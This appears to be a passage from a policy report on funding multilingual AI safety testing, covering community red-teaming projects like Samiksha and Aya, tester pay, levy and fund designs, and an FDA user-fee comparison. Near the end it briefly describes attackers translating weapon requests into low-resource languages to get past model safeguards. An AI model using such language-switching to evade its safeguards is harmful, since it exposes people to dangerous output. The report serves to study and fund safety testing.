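Adan and colleagues make a related criticism that is more about control than money. They looked at 12 African evaluation projects and asked who decided what to test and who controlled the computing, funding and access to models. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control these resources were at most partly independent. The paper uses the term "extractive collaboration" for projects in which African participants supply labor, data or some of the design while others hold the resources and set most of the rules. It puts Kenya's role in the joint exercises in this category.

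Most of the institutes that let others run the models came from rich countries, so poverty alone doesn't explain the arrangement. But if the network stopped, Canada or France could repeat a test on their own more easily than Kenya or Cambodia could. If Singapore lost interest, it is doubtful that Kenya could keep testing in Swahili, or Cambodia in Khmer.

The Kenyan government can still have good reasons to pay for testing. Bad answers harm its citizens, and refusing to test on principle doesn't make a foreign company do it. Tests of a maternal health service or a tax chatbot also benefit Kenyans directly, even if the developer learns something from them. The case for paying is weaker for misuse tests, which mostly protect people elsewhere.

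The objection that poorer countries are subsidizing the testing is weaker when a richer government pays. Singapore seems to have paid much of the cost of testing in Khmer, Lao and Burmese, although institutes in Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar provided experts and checked translations. This is closer to aid for Singapore's neighbors than to a subsidy from them, but it also means Singapore decides whether the testing continues.

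A government could also test first and charge the developer afterwards, as the EU charges large platforms for supervision. Kenya has far less bargaining power than the EU, particularly over models that anyone can download. But it has people who speak Swahili and know how Kenyans get cheated, and the other institutes need them. In return for their work, Kenya could ask for results under the models' real names, a share in deciding what to test, and the computing power and access to run the tests itself.

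## Testing by language communities and volunteers

Kenya's role would be closer to community testing if it gained a say in what to test. A hired tester works through someone else's list of harms, and the client keeps the results. In community testing, speakers help choose the harms, write the prompts in their own language and may own the results. The choice of harms matters because, according to *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), the definition of risk reflects the values and priorities of whoever designs the test.

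Communities and technical testers can also make that choice together. For *DisaBench* (2026), a test of harms to disabled people, over 100 disabled people took part in five workshops. They and experienced red teamers tried out several models. The project kept a category of harm only if it appeared in models' answers and mattered to the people affected. One harm they found, which outsiders would probably have missed, is that answers can get worse once a user mentions a disability.

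Most multilingual projects are a mixture. Somebody pays the speakers, who decide some things but not others.

### Samiksha in India

Samiksha is a large test of how well models answer everyday questions in Indian languages. Three organizations run it: Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, which wants the public to have more say over AI, and Karya, an Indian nonprofit that offers digital work to people on low incomes.

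*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot, which covered health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers first asked five health organizations, four of which already ran chatbots, what people want to know and what a good answer looks like. Fifteen Karya workers, all native speakers, then wrote 810 questions. These included whether papaya leaves help against dengue and whether women who wear jeans at night are less likely to have children. Finally, 23 workers, including 12 of the question writers, rated three models' answers.

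The researchers partly shaped the workers' choices by supplying topics and examples. After an example about snakebite, several workers wrote about rat bites. The 15 writers were young, nearly all had been to university, and all used chatbots regularly, so they can't fully represent older villagers who have never used one.

*Samiksha*, by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, reports on the full version, which has 23,785 questions on health, law, education and finance in 11 languages, including Indian English. It collected about 150,000 human ratings. Some answers to Bengali questions recommended Bangladeshi payment apps or cited Bangladeshi labor law to users in India. Health experts objected to answers that suggest yoga or home treatments alongside advice to see a doctor, because a frightened patient may choose yoga and delay seeing the doctor. A rater with a general list of harms would probably accept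 such an answer.

Automated judges ranked GPT-5 first, but it came last of 14 models when people rated one answer at a time. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that the judges are biased toward GPT-5's style. However, GPT-5 came second when people compared two answers side by side, so its last place doesn't show that Indian users dislike it. The single-answer scores were also close, with the best model at 2.68 and GPT-5 at about 2.43 on a scale from 1 to 3. Raters lower part of this score by ticking faults such as excessive length, so a long, thorough answer could lose points and still win a comparison.

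All the models looked worse in the side-by-side comparisons. Raters called both answers bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time. They chose "both bad" most often for health questions.

Samiksha is only partly a safety test, and is better at finding answers that don't fit local life than at finding dangerous ones. It includes no attempts to misuse a model. In the pilot, workers found it hard to judge whether medical answers were accurate, so in the full version they say instead whether they would trust the answer. A fluent answer with the wrong dose could therefore score well. Experts reviewed only a small set of answers. The questions people wrote from scratch also tended to be less urgent than those that real users send to chatbots.

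### Cohere's Aya prompts

The Canadian developer Cohere paid native speakers to write 7,419 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino for *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024). The company chose the nine categories of harm, such as hate speech and self-harm, and the speakers decided whether each prompt was harmful everywhere ("global") or only in some cultures ("local").

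One Filipino prompt asks why the Badjao shouldn't get an education. An outsider may not know that the Badjao are an Indigenous group whom the Philippine school system has left out. Speakers labeled about a third of all prompts "local", with shares ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. Some of that range may come from confusion about the label, which many earlier submissions had got wrong, according to the instructions.

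Unlike most projects of this kind, Aya went on to make a model safer. The researchers took 100 prompts in each of six languages, used another model to write variations, and retrained a small Aya model on the results. GPT-4 rated about 55% fewer answers as harmful after the retraining. Human raters checked a sample and rated 56.7% of answers as harmful before and 30.5% after, about twice GPT-4's rate each time. GPT-4 and the human raters disagreed on a third of the original model's answers, though the researchers describe the agreement as high.

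Aakanksha and colleagues found that training on local prompts alone reduced global harms by 78%, compared with 66% for global prompts alone. They found this surprising and called for more research. The result comes from one small model, but if it holds more widely, a developer that pays Filipino speakers for local prompts would also make its model safer for everyone else.

The Filipino speakers did not benefit from the repair, because the researchers left out Serbian and Filipino, which the model didn't support. Speakers of those two languages had written 27% of the prompts. Cohere published the prompts, so another developer can use them.

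A developer can also achieve a lot without new prompts from speakers. *Translating Safety* (Peppin, Fadaee and colleagues, 2024) describes how Cohere trained an earlier model, Aya 101, to refuse harmful requests, using prompts that others had already published and machine-translating them into 101 languages. Human experts found that harmful answers to attacks fell by 78–89%, though the model's general quality suffered. This method is cheap and covers many languages, but translated prompts are unlikely to mention local groups such as the Badjao.

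### Smaller projects

Researchers released several safety tests for African languages in 2026, including *UbuntuGuard*, *TukaBench*, *AfriGuard* and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, which covers Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. *TukaBench* also covers Yoruba. Some overlap is useful as a check, and the teams know of each other's work, since Azime and colleagues cite both *UbuntuGuard* and *TukaBench*. But *TukaBench* includes only languages with more than 10 million speakers, so it doesn't help speakers of smaller ones.

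In *TukaBench*, people wrote the new prompts in English, and speakers then translated them and adapted them to local conditions. The speakers therefore had less say over which harms the test covered than the Karya workers had over their questions. Akinode and colleagues also used GPT-5.2 to remove any new prompt that it easily refused. This makes the test harder and helps find weaknesses, but a model's failure rate will be higher than on an ordinary set of harmful requests.

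The smallest projects have one or two people. On the funding site Manifund, Karan Verma, an independent researcher who studied in Punjab, and Jeanne Vincendeau, who studies AI governance, requested between $600 and $3,600. In a hackathon pilot, they had asked models ambiguous or hazardous questions in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Tamil. The English answers seemed to favor evidence, while the others put more weight on community. Whether that makes them less safe depends on the question, since advice to turn to family may help a lonely student but endanger a woman whose husband hits her.

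The minimum of $600 would pay only for AI tools. If all of the other $3,000 went to wages, it would pay for 83 hours of work by each of the two applicants at $18 an hour. With the funding, they hoped to add Mandarin, Cantonese, Spanish and French, and to publish an open benchmark. Neither lists Cantonese among the languages they work in, so they would also have to find a speaker. They had raised no money when they wrote the request.

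### Who paid, and what the unpaid work was worth

Some projects rely on volunteers. For *RedVox* (2026), a safety test of models that process speech, 52 researchers from seven institutions attacked models in five languages without extra pay. The *SASEA Language Working Group*, sponsored by the company Future Ethics, asks volunteers for about two hours a week to build datasets and tests in South and Southeast Asian languages.

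| Project | People | Languages | Pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samiksha pilot (Hamna and colleagues) | 26 Karya workers, five health organizations | Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam | Workers: 10 rupees (12 cents) per question, 20 rupees (23 cents) per rating task. Organizations: nothing |
| Aya prompts (Aakanksha and colleagues) | Native speakers | Eight, from English to Filipino | Paid, rate not published |
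| *RedVox* | 52 researchers | English, German, Italian, French, Spanish | None |
| Working group (Future Ethics) | Volunteers | Telugu, Tamil, Hindi, Bengali, Khmer, Thai, Vietnamese, Indonesian | None mentioned |
| Request on Manifund | Two researchers | English, Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil at first | None at the $600 minimum |

Wages for the Samiksha pilot came to only about $1,300, or $440 per language, if one worker rated each answer and each pair of answers. At the same piece rates, the full version would have cost about $37,500, or $3,400 per language. These figures exclude the salaries of the researchers and coordinators, who trained the workers and gave them individual feedback.

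It was cheap partly because the pay was low. If a question took five minutes to write, which is a guess, a worker earned about $1.40 an hour. A rating task of the same length would have paid $2.80 an hour, and in the pilot it could include recording a spoken explanation for each of four scores. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research, a co-author of both Samiksha papers, says in *Karya is creating ethical AI datasets and lifting rural Indians from poverty* that Karya pays rural Indians 20 times the minimum wage to read text aloud into their phones. For the Samiksha rates to match that, workers would have had to finish each task in far less than five minutes. Bhat and colleagues' weaker claim, that Karya pays substantially above the minimum wage, is easier to believe.

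Most people who join Karya earn little from it in total. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025) reports $3.2 million in wages so far and 134,565 registered workers, an average of $24 each. Many of them may have done only a few tasks. The three workers profiled in the report had earned $333, $464 and $1,500.

The 14 organizations that advised on the full version of Samiksha were not paid for their interviews. Some had also given the researchers real questions from their chatbots' users during the pilot. The organizations may have benefited, because half of the 14 already ran chatbots and could use the results to choose a model. Still, if each gave five hours at $50 an hour (both invented figures), paying them would have added only $3,500 to the budget, less than a tenth of the estimated wages.

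Contestants also aren't paid for failed attempts, as a hired team would expect to be. The organizers of the GSMA's African benchmark kept about one in ten of the 42,000 attacks they received. If each attack took five minutes, contestants spent 3,500 hours on them. At $8.75 an hour, that work would have cost about $30,600.

Volunteer testing is also slow. In the earlier worked example, adapting the 699 prompts and rating two models' answers took 361 hours. Five volunteers who each gave two hours a week would need 36 weeks, and a developer with four releases a year would have replaced the model at least twice by then. A sponsor could pay for the same hours with a few thousand dollars and get the results much sooner.

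Relying on volunteers also favors languages whose speakers have time to spare. *RedVox* is a good example, since all five of its languages have a great deal of digital text and plenty of researchers. (The Singapore challenge's online round did attract hundreds of people from across Asia, but a government organized it and offered prizes.)

Charities sometimes fund larger projects. The Gates Foundation supports Sanmati, a Karya project in which 20,000 low-income women helped identify gender bias in six Indian languages. The project has produced over 15,000 sentences, which Karya plans to turn into a benchmark. Sanmati involved far more people than Samiksha, but it took two and a half years to reach this stage, and a model tested at the start would be long out of date.

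### What developers did with the findings

Cohere could most easily fix the problems that testing found because it paid for the prompts and owned the model. But Aakanksha and colleagues ran their experiment on an older version of a small model. It shows that a few hundred prompts per project can help, but it doesn't show that Cohere's customers received a safer product.

Samiksha has a looser link to developers. In January 2026, the Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* mentioned "signals from AI labs that this approach is useful" and plans to launch benchmarks with Anthropic, but it reported no fix. A month later, Anthropic said that it intended to publish the tests it was building with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project, on areas such as farming and law, and that the tests would inform future models.

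Anthropic had commercial reasons to be interested, since India is the second-largest market for its chatbot and its revenue there had doubled in about four months. It had already spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages and reported better models as a result. Because that work started before the partnership, the improvement can't be attributed to community testing. The ten languages don't include Assamese, the language in which the models in Samiksha differed most in quality.

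Samiksha didn't test any of Anthropic's models. Except for GPT-5, Bhat and colleagues chose models they could run themselves, so that their questions wouldn't leak to developers. As a result, an Indian clinic that uses Claude or Gemini learns nothing about its own model from the test.

Testing has not been repeated consistently. An earlier project, *PARIKSHA*, collected 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages and was supposed to run at regular intervals. Samiksha continues this kind of work with new questions, and it changed its scoring after the pilot. Three models appear in both rounds, but nobody can tell from the scores whether any developer's models have improved.

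Repeating the test on a new model would cost only about $930 in wages across all 11 languages. This estimate uses the pilot's rate and assumes about 4,000 single-answer ratings, the number the full version collected for each of the five models it tested most. Bhat and colleagues plan further rounds with newer models. If they kept some of the questions and the scoring unchanged, they could also measure progress.

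Other countries may copy the method, which would let them run the test themselves without waiting for Microsoft to return. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, Brazil, Uganda and Sri Lanka have shown interest, and Sri Lanka has run a small version that found major gaps in the models' performance.

### The burden on testers

The people who best understand an insult are often the people it hurts. A Badjao tester would probably write better prompts about prejudice against the Badjao than anyone else in the Philippines, but would have to spend the day inventing and reading prejudiced statements about their own community.

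*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) examined red-teaming by people who face stereotypes themselves. Their emotional strain was closely linked to a goal that counted only discriminatory answers as success. They also wanted to see a wider range of safe answers and gentler wording. But after training sessions explained the purpose of the work, participants felt they were doing something worthwhile.

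The study recommends telling people about both sides before they sign up and supporting them after the session. Organizers could also change the goal at little cost, for example by asking testers to collect good answers as well as bad ones. Developers need good answers anyway when they retrain a model.

Samiksha let workers skip any topic, which was sensible because the topics included reproductive health. In *RedVox*, people could take part without agreeing to the release of their recordings, and could withdraw at any time. Separate consent for release matters more for speech than for text, because others may recognize a voice. It also matters more for small languages, because in a community of 5,000, neighbors might guess who wrote an unsigned prompt.

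### Is it fair to ask communities to do this?

The best argument for community testing is that it finds things other tests miss, such as the yoga advice or the Bangladeshi payment apps. It can also give testers skills and income. Two workers in Karya's report said they had learned to use chatbots through the work, and one student could now cover her own expenses. A report full of success stories is weak evidence about the average worker, but it shows that some benefit.

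A language community can write a better answer than a chatbot's, but it can't make the developer use it. The Collective Intelligence Project gives the example of a woman who asks a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, how to stay safe from a violent husband without sending him to jail. The chatbot replies in English with a section of the law. Drawing on a helpline counselor's experience, the project suggests that the chatbot should offer her a confidential helpline in her own language.

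The main objection to volunteer testing is that it gives profitable companies free work. TIME reported that the AI data industry was worth over $2 billion in 2022 and that little of the money had reached data workers in India, Kenya and the Philippines. Volunteers who publish their prompts give them to Google and OpenAI for free. They may accept that if it makes the models safer for their families, but they shouldn't have to choose between unpaid work and an unsafe model. The objection is weaker when volunteers test a local health service, or when they are university researchers who gain a publication from the work.

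Community projects can also lose their funding suddenly, whether it comes from a grant or a company's sponsorship. If Verma and Vincendeau ran out of money after their first benchmark, its results would soon cover only old models.

### Better terms for testers

Paid contracts are the simplest improvement, and they should cover advice as well as prompts and ratings. Hamna and colleagues plan to work out how to pay the organizations they consult. They found that these organizations were willing to help but could spare only a few hour-long sessions, so payment might buy more of their time.

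Karya and the Aapti Institute have written a code of conduct that covers fair pay, informed consent, complaints and transparency. Karya uses it to review its own projects, but other companies are not obliged to adopt it. A developer or government that buys test data could require it in the contract. Karya has also built datasets in 70 languages, while Samiksha covers 11, so a client willing to pay could probably find testers for many languages that Samiksha does not cover.

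Speakers could earn a continuing income by owning the prompts. A Yoruba association could keep its test private and charge each developer for a result, much as owners of medical questionnaires charge for licenses. If five developers each paid $2,000 a year (invented figures), the $10,000 would cover the estimated $9,850 cost of testing one model for a year, but not the cost of testing all five developers' models. Keeping the prompts private would also protect them from contamination. However, the association would have to persuade developers to pay when free prompts exist. Clinics and students who couldn't pay would lose access, though the association could let nonprofits use the test for free.

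Speakers could also ask the developer for a commitment before they start testing. According to the Collective Intelligence Project, which calls such partners a "committed audience", OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute agreed in advance to take the results of public consultations into account in 2023 and 2024. For a safety test, a developer could promise to reply within 60 days with a list of the faults it had fixed, and to let the same speakers test the next version. This would cost the developer little unless the test found a serious fault.

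Testers need legal protection as well. Bhatia and colleagues want AI companies to promise not to sue researchers, and that promise should cover a volunteer in Lagos as well as a university. Groups that want to repair a model themselves can also be restricted by its terms of use. Cohere's terms forbid using its models' output to train other models, and even its own researchers needed a special exception for the Aya experiment. An outside group copying their method would also need permission, or would have to use a model with looser terms.

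## Ways of dividing the cost, compared

Better terms for testers don't settle who pays. In *The Multilingual Divide and Its Impact on Global AI Safety*, Peppin and colleagues (2025) recommend open test sets, funding for the people who label data, and disclosure of which languages developers' safety work covers. They wrote the paper at Cohere, which could use any open test set for free, and they don't name a single payer. Other proposals are often just as vague.

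Most of the options come down to six rules:

1. Developers pay for the languages they claim to support. Microsoft lobbied for this limit in the EU.
2. Developers pay for each language in which use of their model passes a threshold. Nobody seems to have proposed this for AI safety tests, but the EU's Digital Services Act already uses one for online platforms.
3. Developers pay into a common fund in proportion to their revenue. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose something close to this, with contributions of 0.05% of what each company invests in general-purpose AI.
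4. Deployers pay for the languages of their users. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) recommends that people who retrain and deploy models test them in several languages, and whoever does the work usually bears the cost.
5. Governments pay. Kennedy and colleagues defend publicly organized tests, and Kanepajs and colleagues want state support for multilingual AI as well as mandatory assessments. ARI's *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), from an American advocacy group, would have the US government test the models of each large developer itself.
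6. Charities pay. The Gates Foundation already funds some of this work, but charity has few defenders as a permanent solution. Koivula and Tlaie call it unpredictable and insufficient, though they would welcome donations on top of the companies' money.

### Who causes the risk, who benefits and who can afford to pay

Developers decide what their models will answer and can fix those models. Lucas and colleagues say that developers tend to extend a model's abilities to new languages first and do safety work later, and that this work is thinner, with translated data and fewer raters. If so, the gap in safety between languages comes partly from the order developers choose, which is a good reason to charge them for the testing.

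Deployers can also add to the risk. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that retraining a model on harmless text can change how safe it is. The effect depended on the model and the language of the text, and small models changed most. Jacaranda's retrained Llama could therefore be less safe than the original, even if Meta had tested the original thoroughly in Swahili.

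Charging those who benefit makes it harder to say who should pay. Under US guidance from 1959, taxes should fund services that broadly benefit the public, according to *FDA User Fees* (2023), a brief from ASPE, the US health department's policy office. Tests that help prevent misuse protect almost everyone, so by this principle taxpayers should fund them.

However, this case for public money treats the absence of harm as a favor to the public. A factory that stops leaking chemicals into a river doesn't charge the nearby village for clean water. But the factory gives the village little else, while a chatbot may give a Malawian farmer advice that nobody else offers. The case for public money is stronger in languages where developers would otherwise offer nothing than in languages that already bring them a profit.

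Large developers can easily afford the tests, but small ones may not be able to. At the earlier estimate of $9,850 per language, a year of tests in 100 languages costs $985,000 in wages. A start-up with $2 million in revenue would spend nearly half of it on the tests. Anthropic's proposal for mandatory independent tests of catastrophic risks offers one way to separate large developers from small ones. According to Quartz (2026), it would cover only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, from companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development.

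### What each rule encourages

| Who pays | Causes the risk? | Benefits from testing? | Can afford it? | Behavior the rule rewards | Is the tester independent? | Are the smallest languages reached? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers, for supported languages | Yes | Yes, if it brings customers | Mostly | Claiming fewer languages | Not if the developer picks the tester | No |
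| Developers, above a usage threshold | Yes | Yes, if it brings customers | Mostly | Keeping use just below the threshold | Not if the developer picks the tester | No |
| Developers, through a common fund | Yes, as a group | Yes, as a group | Yes, since payments follow size | Understating revenue | Yes, if developers don't run the fund | Yes, if the fund reserves money for them |
| Deployers | Partly | Yes | Banks can, clinics often can't | Buying models that others have tested | Partly, since bad results hurt the service | Only where a deployer serves them |
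| Governments | No | Yes, through their citizens | Rich ones can | Less testing by developers | Mostly | Only if a state takes an interest |
| Charities | No | No | Some can | Projects that appeal to donors | Mostly | Sometimes, until the grant ends |

Making deployers pay creates some useful incentives. A Thai bank that must pay for its own tests has a reason to choose a developer that has already tested in Thai, which rewards that developer. But deployers acting separately waste money by repeating the same tests. If 50 clinics use the same model in Swahili and each pays to adapt the same 699 prompts and rate the answers at $18 an hour, they spend about $241,000 on a test that costs $4,825 to do once. They should share that test and save their money for testing questions specific to their own patients.

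A tester's independence depends on who chooses it as well as on who pays it. Koivula and Tlaie cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and ignored signs of fraud. A small group of Hausa testers that depends on one developer's contracts would face the same temptation. Under Koivula and Tlaie's plan, the fund chooses and pays the testers, and moves them to a different company after a set period.

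A fund with a regular income could also keep testers employed between releases. According to Bhatia and colleagues, technology companies consult outside experts only sporadically and often as an afterthought. A trained Wolof rater who gets no work for a year will probably have found another job.

Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society. But they suggest that the Frontier Model Forum bring the first members together and provide the initial funding. That would give large developers a lot of influence over the fund's first rules, including which languages it tests.

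### Five developers and one language

How much does it matter how developers split the bill? Let F be the one-time cost of writing a test in one language, R the cost of rating one developer's model at each release, and n the number of releases a year. A developer with a share s of the five companies' combined revenue would pay, in the first year:

- F + nR if each developer tests separately
- F/5 + nR if they split the cost of writing the test equally
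- sF + nR if they split the cost of writing the test by revenue
- s(F + 5nR) if a common fund pays for everything and charges by revenue

At the $18 hourly wage from the earlier worked example, F = $3,150 and R = $1,675. Suppose each developer has four releases a year and their revenues (invented here) total $100 billion.

| Developer | Revenue | Separate tests | Writing split equally | Writing split by revenue | Fund pays for everything |
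| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $50 billion | $9,850 | $7,330 | $8,275 | $18,325 |
| B | $30 billion | $9,850 | $7,330 | $7,645 | $10,995 |
| C | $15 billion | $9,850 | $7,330 | $7,173 | $5,498 |
| D | $4 billion | $9,850 | $7,330 | $6,826 | $1,466 |
| E | $1 billion | $9,850 | $7,330 | $6,732 | $367 |
| Total | $100 billion | $49,250 | $36,650 | $36,650 | $36,650 |

Sharing the test saves $12,600, about a quarter of the total. But it makes little difference whether the developers split the cost of writing it equally or by revenue. E saves only about $600 more with a split by revenue, because most of its bill is for rating, and no other developer can use the ratings of E's model.

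Small developers save a lot only if the fund also pays for rating. In that case, any developer with more than about 27% of the combined revenue, including A and B, pays more than it would on its own. A and B might join anyway, since even A's extra $8,475 is negligible for a company with $50 billion in revenue. Over 100 languages, though, the extra comes to nearly $850,000 a year, and A's managers may object to paying for their rivals' tests, so a fund of this kind probably has to be compulsory.

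The result changes if the test is expensive to write. Suppose F is $100,000, perhaps because doctors in several regions have to write questions about local diseases. Separate tests then cost each developer $106,700. Under an equal split, each pays $26,700. Under a split by revenue, A pays $56,700 and E pays $7,700. Every developer saves money under either method, and A would still save if the fund also paid for rating. Voluntary cooperation is therefore most likely on tests that take a lot of expertise to write.

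At the original costs, testing 100 languages for all five developers would come to $3.7 million a year, or about 0.004% of their revenue. Even if management, repairs and specialists made it ten times as expensive, it would be 0.04%. The chief executive of Mistral has proposed a much larger levy to fund cultural industries. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Mistral's CEO Proposes a European Revenue Levy on AI to Compensate Creators*, which relays a report by the news agency AFP, gives the rate as 1.0 to 1.5% of revenue from AI models in Europe. In return, developers would get legal certainty over copyright.

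Koivula and Tlaie estimated in July 2025 that their formula would bring in $10 million to $50 million from each top company. Language testing would compete with every other kind of safety test for that money, but 5% of a $10 million contribution would be enough to pay speakers to test one model in 50 languages for a year.

### The fees drug companies pay for review

The United States has charged drug companies for the review of their products since 1992. Before then, the FDA took an average of 29 months to review an application because it was underfunded. Companies were losing sales and patients were waiting for treatment, so the industry agreed to pay fees in exchange for faster reviews, as ASPE explains.

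A drug application to the FDA that includes clinical data costs $4,600,753 in the 2027 fiscal year, and each approved product costs another $416,857 a year, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. The FDA collected $1.458 billion in fees in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees covered 77% of the $1.76 billion that the agency spent on drug reviews that year, and taxes covered the rest.

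The FDA pools all the fees, so a company doesn't buy the review of its own drug. In 2025, companies paid no fee on 43% of applications (counting an application that owes half the fee as half an application). Most of these were for orphan drugs, which treat rare diseases and so have few customers. Underserved languages with few speakers also offer few customers, and a fund for AI tests could likewise use money from large markets to pay for tests in small ones.

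The law also stops Congress from replacing taxes with fees. The FDA can spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on reviews, based on its 1997 spending and adjusted each year. In 2025 the minimum was $288 million and the agency spent $399 million. A similar rule could stop a government from closing its AI safety institute as soon as developers started to pay.

The fees sped up FDA drug reviews, as the industry wanted. Hayes (2025), in *Yale experts urge reforming*, reports review times of 12 months for standard applications and six for urgent ones. Several studies in the review *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* also attribute faster reviews to the fees or the staff they paid for.

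Critics say the companies got influence as well as speed. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates the terms with the industry in private. *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA* cites research suggesting that these negotiations led to more fast-track approvals and lower scientific standards. Patient groups also wanted speed and supported the fees from the start. One researcher in the *Factors* review linked faster approvals to media attention and the wealth of patient groups.

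The latest negotiations show how payers can change the terms. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that run their first human trials abroad. By April 2026, that proposal had become a discount of about $2 million for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The FDA also wanted a new fee when a company seeks approval to sell an orphan drug for a more common disease. The industry asked for half the normal application fee, and the agency agreed, according to Al-Faruque's *PDUFA VIII* (2026). Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) lists both changes among those that Congress would have to approve. These changes are evidence that the industry influences fees, but not that it influences decisions about whether a particular drug is safe.

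The FDA meets with the public separately from its negotiations with drug companies. Ziaks, Koda and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing public participation in Prescription Drug User Fee Act reauthorization, 2010–2021*, found that 45 of 54 people at the most recent completed round had ties to drug companies. The ties included joint projects as well as money, so these people didn't necessarily speak for the industry. Ziaks and other Yale researchers still consider the fees necessary, but want public representatives present at the negotiations with the companies.

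An AI fund could avoid some of this if the law set contributions by a fixed formula and gave deployers and speakers of the untested languages seats on the board. Otherwise developers could bargain every few years over which languages to leave out.

Drug companies also benefit from the fees they pay the FDA, because they can't sell a drug without approval and a quicker review is worth millions to them. An AI developer that needs no approval gains nothing from a better-funded tester. The fees cover only the FDA's review, and each company pays for its own trials. The closest equivalent in AI would be for developers to run their own tests in Swahili and also pay a public body to check them.

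Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. ASPE estimates that fees make up 0.5 to 2.0% of the cost of developing a new drug, vaccine or complex medical device. The $985,000 for tests in 100 languages would be about 1% of the development cost of a $100 million model. In both industries, companies may pass some of the expense on to customers.

### Would developers block small languages?

A developer that must pay for safety testing in each language it offers could save money by offering fewer. There seems to be no documented case of a developer withdrawing a language to avoid a safety test, but hardly any laws have given developers a reason to.

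A developer can withdraw a claim of support much more easily than it can block a language. Peppin and colleagues point out that Mistral claims to support only a few languages, although people use its models in many more. If developers owed tests only for the languages they claim to support, Mistral would owe far fewer than a rival with the same users and a longer list of supported languages.

A developer that blocks a language loses the customers who use it. At the $20 of profit per subscriber assumed earlier, blocking would be cheaper than a $9,850 test only if the language had fewer than about 500 subscribers. If the duty to test starts at 100,000 users, the test costs at most about ten cents per user, so few developers would give up those users to avoid it. If the duty started at 1,000 users, the test could cost almost $10 per user, and blocking would be much more tempting. A high threshold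 therefore protects small languages from being blocked but leaves them untested.

A common fund mostly removes this trade-off, because the developer's contribution depends on its revenue and not on how many languages its model answers in. The developer therefore gains nothing by blocking Twi before a test. However, if the test finds a serious fault, the developer has to pay for the repair and may prefer to block the language. The fund could offer to pay for examples that the developer can use in retraining. Blocking the language temporarily may be right if the fault is dangerous, but the developer should ask speakers first, since a model with one fault may still be the best source of information they have.

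For languages that nobody will test soon, a clear notice is better than a block. Uppadhyay and colleagues want every release to come with a standard card that lists the tests for each language. In their audit, 35% of releases reported no multilingual dataset. The four releases they credit with multilingual safety tests all came from Anthropic and Cohere, so most of the others would have embarrassing gaps on their cards. A woman who gets health advice by text message will never see the card, but the organization that sends the messages can read it before choosing a model.

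### Models that earn nothing

A levy on model sales would raise nothing from models that developers give away. In the worked example, suppose B gives its models away and earns its $30 billion from advertising. If the fund tests B's models but counts only model sales, B pays nothing and A's bill rises from $18,325 to about $26,200, which gives A good reason to object.

The solution is to base contributions on something other than sales. Meta gives Llama away but spends heavily on AI, so both Koivula and Tlaie's investment formula and the spending test in Anthropic's proposal would require it to contribute. A university that releases a small model would owe little or nothing, and the fund could test the model if many people used it. Similarly, the FDA can waive the fee for a small business's first application.

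Usage thresholds are hard to apply to downloadable models, but a law could require large deployers to report which languages their users write in. Without such reports, governments may have to pay for the testing themselves. In the joint exercise described by Vij and colleagues, the institutes tested two downloadable models at public expense. Public funding is easier to defend for a model developed by a university than for one developed by Google.

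A developer's test also cannot cover every version that other people make from its model. If a fund published the Swahili prompts and tested Meta's original model, Jacaranda would still need to test its own version. Having two people rate one set of answers at $8.75 an hour would cost Jacaranda about $815, plus whatever it spent on questions about pregnancy.

A levy can also miss developers in other countries. The EU can charge a company that sells in Europe, but it would have trouble collecting from one based elsewhere that only posts free models online. Testing those models might have to rely on public or charitable money, even if the rule requires developers to pay.

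### People who switch languages to misuse a model

A usage threshold protects ordinary users of widely used languages, but it does almost nothing to stop someone who translates a request for weapon instructions into Scots Gaelic. The Frontier Model Forum says that a model can also pass a test of language and still fail when the same conversation relies on local idioms or authority structures. Attackers can exploit either weakness, so the number of people who speak a language is a poor measure of the risk.

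Random checks would do better, although they can easily miss a weakness confined to a few languages. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model understands 200 languages well enough to be dangerous, and an independent tester secretly picks 20 of them at each release. If the safeguards are weak in 30 languages, the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is about 97%. If they are weak in only two, the chance is 19%, rising to 57% after four releases with a fresh sample each time.

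At the wages above, each round of testing in 20 languages with ordinary prompts would cost about $96,500 if the tester had to adapt the prompts every time. Tests about weapons would cost far more. Testers could use a cheap automated screen, such as the one Kanepajs and colleagues ran with machine-translated prompts, to find where to look more closely.

The developer shouldn't choose the languages for random checks or learn them in advance, because it could then fix problems in only those languages. The checks are therefore a good fit for a common fund or an AI safety institute. Deployers are poor candidates, since a maternal health service, for example, has no reason to pay for tests of attacks in Scots Gaelic.

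### Combining the rules

No single rule answers all three objections, but some combinations come close:

| Combination | Developers block small languages | Models earn nothing | Attackers switch languages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
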